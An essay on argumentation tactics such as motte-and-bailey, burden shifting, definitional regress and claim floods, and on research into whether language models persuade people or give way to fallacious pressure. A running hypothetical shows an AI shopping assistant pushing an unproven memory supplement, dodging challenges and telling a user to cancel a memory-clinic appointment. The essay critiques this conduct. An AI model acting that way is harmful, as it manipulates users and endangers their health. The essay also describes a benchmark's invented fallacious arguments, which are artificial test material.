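The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the motte-and-bailey in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), where he compared some philosophical doctrines to a type of medieval castle. The castle's stone tower, the motte, was easy to defend but dark and damp. People wanted to be on the land around it, the bailey, which had little more than a ditch to protect it. Under heavy attack they withdrew to the tower, and when the attackers gave up they went back to the land.

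Shackel's simplest case is what he called a Troll's Truism, a slightly ambiguous statement with a trivial true reading and an exciting false one. He later gave the example "Morality is socially constructed." This can mean that people get their beliefs about right and wrong from society, which hardly anyone disputes, or that nothing is really right or wrong.

Speakers can also create a motte by giving a word an arbitrary new meaning. Shackel called this Humpty Dumptying, after the Lewis Carroll character who says that words mean whatever he chooses. Shackel's main example is Michel Foucault, who made dramatic claims about truth and power but also wrote that "truth" should be understood as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel substituted this definition for the word in one of Foucault's passages, the dramatic claims became ordinary remarks about institutions.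 In another passage, Shackel marked fourteen references to truth and judged that eight used only the new sense, three only the ordinary sense, and three both at once.

Shackel considered whether Foucault's defenders could reply that he was proposing a theory of truth and not redefining a word. If a belief is true whenever society produces it in the right way, then the belief that the sun goes round the earth was true when society produced it. But that belief is true only if the sun does go round the earth, so at that time it must have done. This is absurd, so the theory is false. If Foucault was only redefining the word, his statements may be correct, but they aren't about truth.

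Shackel distinguished Humpty Dumptying, in which a speaker gives a word a new meaning, from ordinary equivocation, which exploits different meanings the word already has. People would notice a brand-new meaning, so the speaker first has to convince them that it reveals something profound about the concept.

Shackel also claimed that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte-and-bailey is "invariably fatal" to it. *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* (2016) accepts the general idea but objects that obscurities in his discussion complicate his stronger claims, including this one. For example, it is unclear who must be able to defend the bold claim. A pharmacologist with trial data might easily defend a claim about Veltorin that a shopping assistant can't. The diagnosis shows that people have been avoiding defending a claim, which is a good reason to stop relying on their word, but someone else may still be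 able to defend it.

In September 2014, Shackel returned to the motte-and-bailey doctrine on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. Other writers had taken up the concept by then, some calling it a fallacy and others strategic equivocation. He replied that strictly it is neither. By a fallacy he meant an invalid argument, and a doctrine is a body of statements, not an argument. Equivocation means changing the sense of a term, but a speaker can switch from one statement to another while every word keeps its meaning. He added that the doctrine makes fallacies easy to commit. The crudest is "Motte, therefore Bailey", in which the speaker offers the case for the safe claim as if it were a case for the bold one.

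Whether the motte-and-bailey is a fallacy depends partly on how "fallacy" is defined. If fallacies include dialogue moves as well as arguments, as they do in pragma-dialectics, then retreating from a claim and later returning to it without defending it is a fallacy. But Shackel was right that this needn't involve equivocation. A detector that looks only for words with two meanings will miss an assistant that says Veltorin restores memory and then, when challenged, says that it contains vitamins.

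### From doctrines to conversations

Most people who know the phrase "motte-and-bailey" probably learned it, directly or indirectly, from Scott Alexander. *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, posted on his blog Slate Star Codex in November 2014, describes the tactic as a sequence. Someone makes a bold, controversial statement. When challenged, they say they only meant something obvious, and that the critic is silly to dispute it. When the argument is over, they go back to the bold statement.

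This changed the concept in several ways. Shackel had been analysing philosophers' published work, while Alexander's sequence could occur in any conversation. Alexander also wrote about the motte-and-bailey as a fallacy, two months after Shackel had said it wasn't one. He found examples in religion, feminism and quack medicine. A quack promises to cure cancer, answers sceptics by pointing out that even a placebo can relieve stress, and then goes back to promising cures. Alexander also reported critics' complaint that his own circle, the rationalist community, defines rationality as whatever helps people achieve their goals, then treats agreement with that definition as agreement that everyone should learn Bayesian statistics.

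Alexander paired the motte-and-bailey with "weak-manning", which means attacking a real but unrepresentative opponent. Weak-manning replaces a strong position with a weak one that is easier to attack, while a motte-and-bailey replaces a weak position with a strong one that is easier to defend. He pointed out that two people who know both terms can accuse each other indefinitely. He suggested debating specific statements instead of whether something as vague as "feminism" or "religion" is good.

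Alexander's version is more useful than Shackel's for checking a language model's output, because a reader can find the steps in a transcript. It also makes the accusation easier to misuse, because many of his examples concern whole movements, whose members say different things.

### Claim, challenge and return

Suppose Ruth's three-month supply runs out, and she goes back to the assistant and mentions that she has an appointment at a memory clinic. The assistant tells her again that Veltorin restores memory in people over sixty. This time she asks which trial showed that. The assistant replies that it only meant Veltorin contains B vitamins, which the brain needs, and asks whether she disputes that. She doesn't. It then tells her that, since Veltorin will restore her memory, she can order another six months' supply and cancel the appointment.

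A commitment store of the kind Hamblin proposed makes the shift visible.

| Point in the conversation | What the assistant has asserted and not withdrawn | Support so far for "restores memory" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening claim | Veltorin restores memory | None |
| Reply to Ruth's question | Veltorin contains B vitamins, and the brain needs them | None |
| Ruth agrees about vitamins | The same | None |
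| Final advice | The same, and Veltorin restores memory | None |

The bold claim leaves the record when Ruth asks for evidence and reappears once she has stopped asking. In between, the assistant establishes only something she never doubted. This suggests a test with three parts:

1. The speaker asserts a bold claim.
2. When someone challenges it, the speaker denies having made it or softens it to a weaker one.
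3. The speaker later relies on the bold claim again without giving new support for it.

All three parts are necessary. People regularly make bold claims and then soften them, often for good reasons, so the sequence is objectionable only when the speaker returns to the bold claim without supporting it. The test also doesn't require judging how defensible the claim is, because it concerns only what the speaker did when asked to defend it.

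A speaker can rely on a claim without repeating it. The assistant might have left out the words "since Veltorin will restore her memory" and just told Ruth to cancel the appointment. Ruth can check for this with Shackel's method of substitution, by putting the weaker claim in front of the advice and seeing whether the advice still makes sense. The weaker claim, that Veltorin contains B vitamins, gives her no reason to cancel her appointment at the memory clinic, so the assistant must still be relying on the bold claim.

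The test also requires a way to decide what counts as new support. The assistant could say that the vitamins are its evidence, which would be Shackel's "Motte, therefore Bailey". The ratio that measured the strength of Rowe's warning also shows how little this evidence can be worth. With B for the bold claim and M for the weaker one, it is

P(M | B true) ÷ P(M | B false)

The top number can't be more than 1, so the ratio can't be more than 1 ÷ P(M | B false). Suppose 95% of memory capsules that don't work contain B vitamins. Then the ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. If Ruth thought there was a 30% chance that Veltorin restores memory, learning about the vitamins should raise her estimate to about 31% at most. The assistant can safely retreat to the weaker claim because it would probably be true whether or not Veltorin worked, but that also makes it almost useless as evidence that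 Veltorin works.

Software can already keep a record like the one in the table. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a debating platform on which a language model classifies each sentence as a claim, a challenge, a concession, a retraction or another kind of move, and updates each speaker's commitments accordingly. The model also determines whether two differently worded commitments mean the same thing. Detecting shifted claims can easily go wrong at this step, because a program will miss a shift if it treats "supports memory" and "restores memory" as equivalent, and will report false shifts if it treats every rewording as a new claim.

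### Hard cases

**Honest retraction.** Suppose the assistant answers Ruth's question by admitting that it knows of no trial and withdrawing the claim. A good discussion partner should do this. In *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999), Erik Krabbe, who developed dialogue rules with Walton, observed that someone who never retracts anything, even when faced with convincing arguments, is hardly reasonable. Krabbe would let people withdraw an assertion without justifying the withdrawal, since they are giving in, but he would make them accept the consequences. In one example, Peter says that the skating weather will last, because John says that the almanac says so. When Olga questions the almanac, Peter switches to the weather reports. He then loses the whole argument from the almanac, including the assumption that John is reliable.

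Likewise, if the assistant withdraws its claim about memory, it can no longer use that claim as a reason for Ruth to cancel her appointment. It passes the test if it stops using the claim this way. It also passes if it finds a good trial the next day and makes the claim again, because the trial is new support.

Models sometimes retract claims that they should have kept. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that under sustained pressure, every model tested eventually accepted, or suspended judgement on, false claims that it had at first rejected in terms such as "absolutely incorrect". The models first conceded abstract points about their own confidence, then extended those concessions to matters of fact. The researchers looked for at least one successful line of pressure for each model and claim, so the result doesn't show how often models give way in ordinary use. It does show that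 a model can drop a bold claim because of pressure, with no plan to return to it, so softening alone is poor evidence of a motte-and-bailey.

**Clarifying a badly worded claim.** The assistant might say that it put the point badly and meant only that Veltorin can help people who lack vitamin B12, since a deficiency can cause memory problems. If it then suggests that Ruth have her B12 level checked, it is acting on the clarified claim, and she has learned something useful. A retreat can use exactly the same words as a clarification, so Ruth has to see what the assistant does next to tell which it is.

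A model may also return to an earlier claim because it never fully abandoned it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, gave two Gemini models writing, planning and coding tasks that began with an ambiguous request and clarified it later. In the paper's illustration, a user wants help with a memo for a "review", and the assistant assumes a board meeting. The user explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a rollout failed. The assistant accepts this and adds the causes, but the memo still reads as if it were written to impress a board. Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded on 42.8% of the tasks when the ambiguous request came first and 50.0% when the clarification came first, although it had equivalent information by the end in both cases.

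Nobody was arguing in these tasks, and the user made the correction. But an assistant could make the same mistake after correcting itself, by telling Ruth that it meant only the vitamins and then writing advice that still reflects its original claim. The test would flag this, and I think it should, because Ruth would still miss her appointment.

If the assistant had told Ruth from the start that Veltorin might help some people a little, and had repeated this when she questioned it, its claim wouldn't have shifted. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) made a similar distinction in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*. They asked nine models for verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas, then asked them Walton's critical questions. The models were free to give conditional verdicts, but their scores fell if they added conditions only after being questioned.

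The models contradicted or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of the scored defences. The least stable model did so in 9.3% of its defences, but it hedged or weakened its position in 75%. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their scoring whether a particular qualification was justified. Each exchange ended with the model's answers, so the figures measure how often models soften a claim under questioning, but not how often they later return to the original version.

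An opening hedge doesn't excuse a bolder claim later. If the assistant says that Veltorin might help, then tells Ruth to cancel her appointment because Veltorin will help, it has moved to the bold claim without being challenged. The three-part test misses this because the bold claim comes last. Substituting the hedged claim for the bold one still exposes the shift, because "Veltorin might help" is no reason to cancel.

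Suppose the packet says Veltorin restores memory, while the assistant says only that it contains vitamins. The two count as different speakers with separate commitment stores, so the assistant hasn't shifted its claim unless it adopts the packet's. Shackel agreed that different people saying different things isn't a fallacy. But he thought people who declare support for the same doctrine are open to criticism if some of them advance the bold version while relying on others to defend the safe one.

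Language models complicate this because one model talks to many people. It could give Ruth the safe claim because she asks for evidence, and the bold one to the next customer, who doesn't. Neither transcript would show the model returning to the bold claim, but it would be doing what Alexander's quack does when he leaves the sceptics for more trusting patients. A developer could catch this only by comparing the model's answers to customers who challenge it with its answers to those who don't.

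### When the accusation is the straw man

Critics of the motte-and-bailey concept worry that it lets people attack views their opponents never held. Randy Harris, a professor of rhetoric, made this objection early, in *Commentary on Shackel* (2003), a response to a conference paper that preceded Shackel's article. Jamal (2023), in a Philosophy Forum thread titled *The motte-and-bailey fallacy*, quotes Harris's charge that Shackel is "just as guilty of avoiding a true fight". Jamal explains why a motte-and-bailey is easy to mistake for a straw man. In a motte-and-bailey, the speaker replaces their own bold claim with a safe one, whereas in a straw man, the critic replaces the speaker's safe claim with a bold one. Either way, the speaker defends the safe claim while the critic insists that the speaker meant the bold one.

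*Mottes, Baileys, Strawmen, and Cherry Groves* (2021) describes such an accusation from the accused person's perspective. Its author had denied that critical race theory as a whole requires everyone to defer to whatever members of a minority say about racism. When an opponent called this a retreat to the motte, the author replied that the movement had never occupied the bailey. He added that finding a few people who hold the extreme view wouldn't settle the matter, because any academic field contains some people who say foolish things.

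The objection is valid against loose accusations, but the three-part test addresses most of it. An accuser has to quote the sentence in which this speaker made the bold claim, the reply that withdrew or softened it, and the later statement or advice that depends on it. Ruth's transcript contains all three. If she could find no sentence in which the assistant claimed that Veltorin restores memory, and no advice that assumed it, she would be attacking a straw man, even if she could quote another supplement enthusiast who made the claim.

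Quotation doesn't settle every case, because people can disagree about what a sentence asserts. If the assistant had opened with "Veltorin brings your memory back to life", Ruth could reasonably have taken that as a promise, and the assistant could have called it a figure of speech. She can avoid that argument by asking whether the assistant would still advise her to cancel the appointment if Veltorin only supplied vitamins. If the answer is no, she should keep the appointment, and if it is yes, the assistant should give her a reason that doesn't depend on Veltorin restoring memory.

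## Burden shifting, endless demands for definition and floods of claims

Ruth can expose a shifted claim by quoting three passages from the transcript. Other tactics succeed by giving her more work than she has time for. A single sentence can ask her to disprove a claim, define a word or consider another point in Veltorin's favour, and answering it can take an hour, whether or not Veltorin works.

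### What it costs to answer

Suppose the assistant gives Ruth twelve reasons to buy Veltorin: it contains a herb that monks have used for centuries, it sells well in Japan, memory clinics tend to overlook nutrition, and so on. Suppose also that each reason takes ten seconds to state but four minutes to answer, because Ruth has to find a source, read it and decide whether it has anything to do with her memory. The whole list then takes two minutes to state and 48 minutes to answer. If her bus leaves in ten minutes, she can answer only two of the twelve reasons.

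She would also leave ten unanswered if half the reasons had been good, because checking a true claim takes about as long as checking a false one. The number she leaves unanswered depends on her free time and is almost no evidence of whether Veltorin works, so an onlooker who is impressed by unanswered reasons will be persuaded about as often when the product doesn't work as when it does.

Programmers know a version of this as Brandolini's law, after Alberto Brandolini, who remarked in 2013 that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. That was a quip, not a measurement, and the real ratio varies. Ruth could check a claim that Veltorin contains caffeine by reading the packet. Language models make floods cheaper, since one can write twelve reasons in a few seconds. A second model could also check them quickly, but then Ruth has to decide whether to trust the second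 model. (Obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can locate, are a harder version of the same problem.)

### Who owes support for what

The burden of proof normally falls on whoever makes a claim. Bodlović (2020) describes it broadly as a duty to support a position once someone challenges, rejects or contradicts it. Without this duty, anyone could fill a conversation with claims and leave other people to disprove them.

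Van Laar and Krabbe (2011) argue in *The burden of criticism* that a critic's obligations depend on whether she doubts a claim or denies it. If Ruth says "Are you sure?" or "I don't think you'll convince me", she is expressing doubt and doesn't have to give evidence that Veltorin fails. If she says "It doesn't work", she has made a claim of her own and must support it.

The arguer can still ask a doubter for help. In one of van Laar and Krabbe's examples, Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks if he is sure, and he asks why she doubts it. Van Laar and Krabbe think Bruce's question is usually a good move. He still has to defend his statement about the phosphorus, but he could learn from Wilma's answer which objection he needs to address. They don't strictly require her to answer, but they think a good critic would.

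Wilma has to do more if she challenges a presumption, something both sides took for granted at the start. Biologists who discuss a test tube normally presume that life needs phosphorus. If Wilma suggests that arsenic might take its place, Bruce can ask her to explain her doubt and to argue that the question deserves reopening. Even then, she doesn't have to prove that life without phosphorus exists.

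The burden of replying also shifts once the assistant has met its own. If it shows Ruth a large placebo-controlled trial in which people's memory improved, a reasonable reply from her needs to say what is wrong with the trial, not just repeat that she is unconvinced.

Burden shifting means demanding support from someone who doesn't owe it, instead of giving the support one owes. When Ruth asked the assistant for evidence, it shifted the burden by asking whether she knew of a study showing that Veltorin fails. It could fairly have asked what kind of evidence would persuade her.

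### When nobody has found anything

A shifted burden often leads to an argument from ignorance, such as "Ruth can't name a study in which Veltorin failed, so Veltorin works." As with Hahn and Oaksford's drug test, this inference is good only if someone has looked properly for failures.

Sometimes the absence of evidence is close to conclusive. Suppose Ruth wants to know whether the manufacturer has recalled her batch, and the law requires the regulator to list every recall on the day it happens. If her batch isn't on the list, she can be nearly certain that it hasn't been recalled.

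Ruth can also make a reasonable argument from absence against Veltorin, because the packet cites no trial. Suppose that 70% of memory products that work have a published trial in their favor, compared with 5% of those that don't work. The chance of finding no trial is then 30% if Veltorin works and 95% if it doesn't, a ratio of about 0.32. If Ruth initially thought there was a 30% chance that it worked, she should now think the chance is 12%. But if trials were so expensive that only 10% of the products that work had one, her estimate should fall only to 29%.

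Ruth and the assistant both argue from the absence of a study. Her argument is probably better, because a manufacturer has good reason to pay for evidence that its capsule works, while hardly anyone would pay to show that an obscure capsule doesn't work.

### Rigour for one side only

A speaker can accept the burden of proof but hold their own evidence to a lower standard than their opponent's. Suppose the assistant offers letters from three satisfied customers as proof that Veltorin works. Ruth replies that it did nothing for her neighbour Tom. The assistant tells her that one man's experience is no substitute for a controlled trial, which is true, but neither are the letters. Ruth can check for a double standard by asking whether the assistant would accept three letters from customers who had got worse.

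Unequal standards can be fair if the reason for them doesn't depend on which side someone favours. Criminal courts require stronger proof from the prosecution than from the defence because they regard convicting an innocent person as an especially bad mistake. A claim that conflicts with much existing evidence also needs more support than one that fits it.

The second reason is easy to abuse. Doctors used to believe that stomach acid caused ulcers, and they dismissed early evidence that a bacterium was responsible. A FutureLearn course recounts that a double-blind trial of antibiotics clearly demonstrated the bacterium's role in 1988. The US National Institutes of Health didn't accept antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. The course quotes the view that doctors had treated the acid theory as a default, "placing too heavy a burden on the bacterial theory".

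Scientists do need defaults, because they don't have time to answer every challenge to an established view, just as Ruth doesn't have time to answer twelve claims before her bus leaves. The mistake over ulcers was to keep the default for years after a trial that should have overturned it.

### Definitional regress

The assistant's last move against Ruth was to say that the answer depended on what "works" means. If she had defined it as remembering people's names, the assistant could have asked which people, and how long after meeting them. Definitional regress means answering each definition with a demand to define its terms, so that nobody ever discusses the claim itself. The phrase is a descriptive label rather than an established term in argumentation theory, and the standard lists of fallacies don't include it.

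An infinite regress argument is a respectable way to refute a theory, unlike endless demands for definition. According to *What is an Infinite Regress Argument?* (Gratton, 1997), most of these arguments combine a general rule with a starting case to produce a new case, to which the rule applies again. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used one against the theory that an intelligent act always follows intelligent planning. Intelligent planning is itself an intelligent act, so it would need earlier planning, and so on without end. If the theory were true, nobody could ever start to act intelligently. People do act intelligently, so the theory is false.

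The same kind of argument refutes the rule the assistant is relying on. If people had to define every word in a claim before discussing it, they would also have to define the words in those definitions, and so on. Nobody could discuss anything, including the assistant's claim about Veltorin. The series need not be infinite. Gratton points out that if every teacher learned to teach from another teacher, a small group could still have taught one another. Definitions can also be circular, because a dictionary contains a limited number of words, but Ruth would still have no answer.

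Not every regress is a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of the natural numbers, which never run out because each has a successor. A speaker can also stop a regress for a good reason, which Gratton explains requires showing that what made the earlier steps necessary doesn't apply to the next one. Ruth might need to say that by "works" she means remembering names, but she doesn't need to define "names" if both parties already understand the word.

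### The Socratic fallacy

In 1966, the philosopher Peter Geach accused Plato's Socrates of a related mistake, now known as the Socratic fallacy. Loosely, it is the belief that people can't discuss a thing until they have defined it. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes the two propositions that Geach attributed to Socrates:

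- To know that you are applying a term correctly, you must be able to give a general criterion for applying it.
- It is no use trying to find out what the term means by giving examples.

Geach replied that people know many things without being able to define the words they use to express them, and that examples can be more useful than a formal definition. Two people can start from acts they agree are brave and look for a definition of bravery, or start from an agreed definition and use it to decide whether a particular act was brave.

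Scholars disagree about whether Socrates made this mistake. In the dialogue *Laches*, he accepts that soldiers who hold their position are brave, then asks what they have in common with other brave people, which looks like reasoning from examples. Wolfsdorf nevertheless concludes that Plato's Socrates holds a strong version of the principle, at least about virtue, in which someone who doesn't know what a virtue is can't know anything of ethical substance about it. *Socrates, the 'What is F-ness?' Question, and the Priority of Definition* (2022) calls the principle implausible and finds it in tension with Socrates' method, which relies on facts that the principle implies he can't know yet. According to *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, the principle is harmless once readers understand what Plato meant by knowledge.

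Even if that defence succeeds, it doesn't help the assistant, because Ruth is using "know" in its everyday sense, and in that sense she can know that her memory has improved without being able to define memory. But Geach allowed that discussion can be futile when people agree neither on any examples of a thing nor on any criterion for it, because they can't tell whether they are talking about the same thing. Asking for a definition at that point is helpful.

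### When a request for a definition is fair

Some disputes do depend on the meaning of a word. *When Meaning Becomes Controversial* (Pruś and Macagno, 2024) discusses Casey Martin, a professional golfer whose circulatory disorder made it difficult to walk long distances. In 1997 he asked to use a golf cart in PGA Tour events. The Tour refused, arguing that walking was an integral part of the game, so the courts had to consider what golf is. The Supreme Court ruled in Martin's favour in 2001. Justice Stevens wrote that the essence of golf had always been making shots, while Justice Scalia thought the sport's ruling body should decide.

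Pruś and Macagno propose eight critical questions for evaluating semantic arguments, which are arguments that rely on a new or disputed meaning. The questions also suggest what someone could legitimately want from a definition. The examples on the right are requests Ruth could make about the claim that Veltorin restores memory.

| Critical question, in short | A fair request |
|---|---|
| Is the rule for applying the word explicit, and is it a definition or only a sign? | Is a better test score what you mean by restored memory, or just a sign of it? |
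| What exactly does the word refer to here? | Memory for names, or for where I put things? |
| What type of definition is it, and does it suit its purpose? | Will it help me decide whether I still need the clinic? |
| Does it express the word's meaning, without formal flaws? | You say it "revitalises recall". What does that mean? |
| Are its consequences acceptable? | Does coffee restore memory by that definition? |
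| What reasons support it? | Why does feeling sharper count as remembering better? |
| Who has the authority to define the word? | Is that a doctor's definition or the manufacturer's? |
| Does the thing in question fit the definition? | Did anybody's memory improve in that way? |

In one case study, Pruś and Macagno apply several of these questions to a document from UEFA, European football's governing body, that defined racism as belief in the superiority of a race, religion or ethnic group. They object that including religion merges two kinds of discrimination and that UEFA gave no reason for the change. They add that the definition could lead to players being punished for crossing themselves on the pitch.

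People can also use any of these questions to waste time. A question wastes time if its answer couldn't change the verdict. To check, Ruth can list the reasonable meanings of the disputed word and work out what she would conclude under each. If the conclusion is always the same, she doesn't need to choose a meaning.

The same request for a definition can be fair or obstructive. Pruś and Macagno borrow a famous legal example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. If someone arrives on an electric scooter, it is fair to ask what counts as a vehicle, because some definitions include scooters and others don't. If someone drives in with a lorry, the question only delays the fine, because every reasonable definition includes lorries.

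The assistant's question to Ruth fails the test. The assistant had no evidence that Veltorin helped people remember names, find their keys or improve by any amount, so its claim was unsupported whichever meaning she chose. The question would have been fair if a trial had found that people remembered more names but mislaid their keys as often as before. Even then, the assistant should have explained what it meant by "restores memory" instead of asking Ruth, because it had made the claim.

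Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning in *Arguing "By Definition"*. Suppose Socrates is about to drink hemlock, but someone has seen him with herbalists who may have been preparing an antidote. Agreeing that he is human won't settle whether he will die. Discussing what hemlock does to the body and whether anything can counteract it would be more useful.

The test requires people to agree on which meanings are reasonable. The assistant could suggest that "restores memory" means "does no harm to memory", which might well change the verdict. Ruth can then ask what supports that meaning, since hardly anyone would understand the phrase that way. A detector would need the same judgement, and so would a model trained to criticise other models' answers, because it might otherwise nitpick their wording.

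### Floods of claims and questions

A Gish gallop is the tactic of winning a debate by making weak claims faster than the other side can answer them. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named it in 1994 after Duane Gish, a creationist known for debating this way. A long list of reasons isn't necessarily a gallop. A doctor who suspects heart failure might mention a dozen findings that are each inconclusive but together make a strong case.

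Ruth can tell the two apart by asking what would happen if one of the reasons turned out to be false. The doctor should become less confident with each finding that turns out to be wrong. If Ruth discovers that no monks ever used the herb, and the assistant switches to a story about long-lived fishermen and recommends Veltorin as warmly as before, then the claim about the monks can't have been supporting the recommendation.

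She can ask the assistant for its strongest reason and spend her four minutes on that instead of answering all twelve. If it is worthless, she has little reason to expect better from the other eleven. If she doesn't trust the assistant to choose, she can check three at random, which takes twelve minutes. If half the list were sound, there would be only a 9% chance that all three were worthless, so three failures would be good evidence that less than half the list is sound. They wouldn't rule out one or two good reasons, since with two there would be a 55% chance of missing both. She needs to choose at random because the three silliest reasons may be worse than the rest.

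A questioner can also flood a conversation with questions and, by asserting nothing, never have to support anything. People call this "just asking questions", or sealioning, after a 2014 webcomic in which a sea lion follows a couple around and politely demands evidence for a passing remark.

Macagno, commenting on van Laar's *Criticism in need of clarification*, observes that criticising a position presupposes an implicit reason for not accepting it, which the critic can state and defend. But van Laar and Krabbe usually let critics keep their reasons to themselves, so their rules permit a bare "why?" even when it is unhelpful. The verdict test is stricter. Suppose Ruth has asked the assistant fourteen questions about how the factory makes the capsules, and no answer to a fifteenth could affect whether she buys them. The assistant can reasonably stop answering and ask what she still wants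 to know about Veltorin itself.

### A ledger of who owes what

A burden ledger records the support each speaker still owes, whereas a commitment store records assertions. An entry goes in when someone challenges a claim, and it comes out when the speaker supports or withdraws the claim, or when the challenger explicitly accepts it. The ledger for Ruth's first conversation looks like this.

| Point in the conversation | What the assistant owes | What Ruth owes |
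|---|---|---|
| Ruth asks for evidence | Evidence that Veltorin restores memory | Nothing |
| It says that nutrition affects the brain | The same, since this doesn't show that Veltorin does anything | Nothing |
| It asks for a study showing that Veltorin fails | The same | Nothing, because she has only expressed doubt |
| It asks what "works" means | The same, and an explanation of what it meant by "restores memory" | Nothing, though it would help to say what she hopes to remember |
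| Ruth gives up | The same | Nothing |

Ruth stopped asking and bought the capsules, but she never said she accepted the claim, so the assistant still owes her the evidence. The ledger also shows that the assistant's three replies only added to the evidence it owed.

If Ruth had said that Veltorin does nothing, her column would contain an entry too. She could look for evidence or retreat to saying she has seen no reason to think it works. If she failed to prove her claim, the assistant's entry would still remain. Van Laar and Krabbe note that a failed defence of one claim doesn't mean anyone can successfully defend its opposite.

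### A sceptic who doesn't understand

A ledger that counted every repeated request for a definition as obstruction would be unfair to people who are confused. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth's sister Nadia that Veltorin builds cognitive reserve. She asks what cognitive reserve is, and the assistant replies that it is the resilience of neural networks under load. She then asks what "resilience" means here, and after that what "load" means.

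The assistant made the claim, so it owes Nadia a version she can understand, and it hasn't provided one. Her response to each definition is to request another, which looks like definitional regress, but the assistant's definitions create the need for these requests. They fit the regresses Gratton describes, in which each solution to a problem creates another problem of the same kind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a regress that goes back to the philosopher F. H. Bradley. Someone asks what it means to say that an apple has the property of being red. One answer is that the apple is bound to redness. But being bound to redness is also a property of the apple, so the same question comes up again. The answer is useless to anyone who didn't already understand such statements, although it may satisfy someone who did and wanted to know what makes them true.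 Likewise, a neurologist might be content with the assistant's definitions while Nadia learns nothing from them.

Asking Nadia which definition would change her mind won't help, because she doesn't yet know what the claim is. She still passes the verdict test, because she has no verdict yet and an answer she understood could let her reach one.

Geach's advice suggests giving Nadia an example. The assistant could describe two people whose brain scans show the same damage. One still does her own accounts, while the other gets lost on the way home. The first has more cognitive reserve. If Nadia was sincere, she will probably stop asking about words and ask whether anyone has shown that Veltorin makes people more like the first. The assistant should then give her evidence rather than more definitions. If she instead asks what counts as doing one's accounts, the assistant can ask how the answer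 would affect her opinion of Veltorin.

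## Which tactics move human and model judges

Ruth is invented, so her defeats show how sophistical tactics could work but not how well they work in practice. To measure this, researchers have had models argue with thousands of people and with other models, and recorded whether their positions changed. When reading the results, it is easy to confuse the claims that models persuade, that they persuade by using fallacies, and that fallacies persuade better than sound arguments. For example, if the assistant had persuaded Ruth by describing a good trial of Veltorin, it would have done so without any fallacy.

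The experiments leave little doubt that models can persuade. They also show that fallacious arguments can change models' answers, although those arguments usually contained invented facts too. Few experiments have compared fallacies with sound arguments, so there is very little evidence that fallacies work better.

### Fallacies against models that know the answer

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoFa, a benchmark that tests whether a model that can answer a factual question correctly will change its answer under pressure. LoFa has 1,952 questions with known answers, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust (oxygen). Nearly every question comes with ten arguments for a wrong answer, one for each of ten fallacy types, and each argument has three instalments.

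One software component retrieved true facts from Wikipedia, a language model invented false ones that sounded scientific, and other models combined the two into arguments that used the assigned fallacies. Another model checked that each argument contained the right fallacy and sent back any that didn't. Its verdicts matched those of a five-person panel more than 95% of the time.

The test has three steps:

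1. The model answers the question. If it is wrong, the test stops.
2. The model hears the false answer with no argument for it. If it accepts this, the test stops.
3. The model hears up to three instalments of a fallacious argument and answers the question again after each.

The score is called LFR@k, for logical fallacy resistance after k rounds:

LFR@k = (questions answered correctly or with "don't know" after round k) ÷ (questions that passed steps 1 and 2)

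Suppose a model passes the first two steps on 1,400 questions. After three rounds, it still answers 1,000 correctly and answers "don't know" to another 50. Its LFR@3 is 1,050 ÷ 1,400, or 75%. Because uncertain answers count as resistance, a model would score 100% even if the arguments moved it to "don't know" on every question.

Shen and colleagues tested six models that date from 2022 to 2024. The table gives LFR@3, averaged over the benchmark's four sets of questions.

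| Model | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Straw man | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 26% | 44% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70% | 20% | 45% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77% | 29% | 57% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 56% | 59% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 80% | 78% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 87% | 85% | 80% |

(GPT-4's figure for authority is the mean of its four results. The paper's own average, 71%, repeats the result from one set.)

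Shen and colleagues conclude that equivocation and straw man arguments are especially effective. That is clearly true for the Llama models, but appeals to authority most often persuaded the other three models. Llama models with more parameters resisted better overall, with average resistance rising from 60% for the smallest to 77% for the largest, but the largest did barely better than the smallest against equivocation. On one set of questions, telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2 points.

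One transcript suggests why equivocation worked so well on Llama. The 70B model correctly said that Qatar would host the 2022 World Cup. The persuader argued that Brazil was the real host, defining hosting first as creating the atmosphere, then as supplying the players, and finally as controlling the broadcasts. The model at first defended the usual meaning, then called Brazil the "spiritual host", and finally chose Brazil when asked the original question again. These arguments are closer to persuasive definitions than to equivocation, since the persuader states each new meaning openly. Llama seems to have accepted a new meaning of "host" and then used it to answer a question that was asked with the usual meaning.

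LoFa can't show that the fallacies themselves made models give way. The second step gave a false claim without reasons, while the arguments in the third also added length, repetition and forged evidence. One appeal to authority cites a Dr Helena Richter, chair of the International Geological Union, whose team has supposedly found that silicon makes up 62% of the crust. If she were real and had published this finding, citing her would be as fair as citing Dr Mensah on bleeding. A model that accepts this argument may be reasoning acceptably from a false premise. To separate the effect of the fallacy from that of the forged facts, researchers would need arguments that use the same facts without the fallacy.

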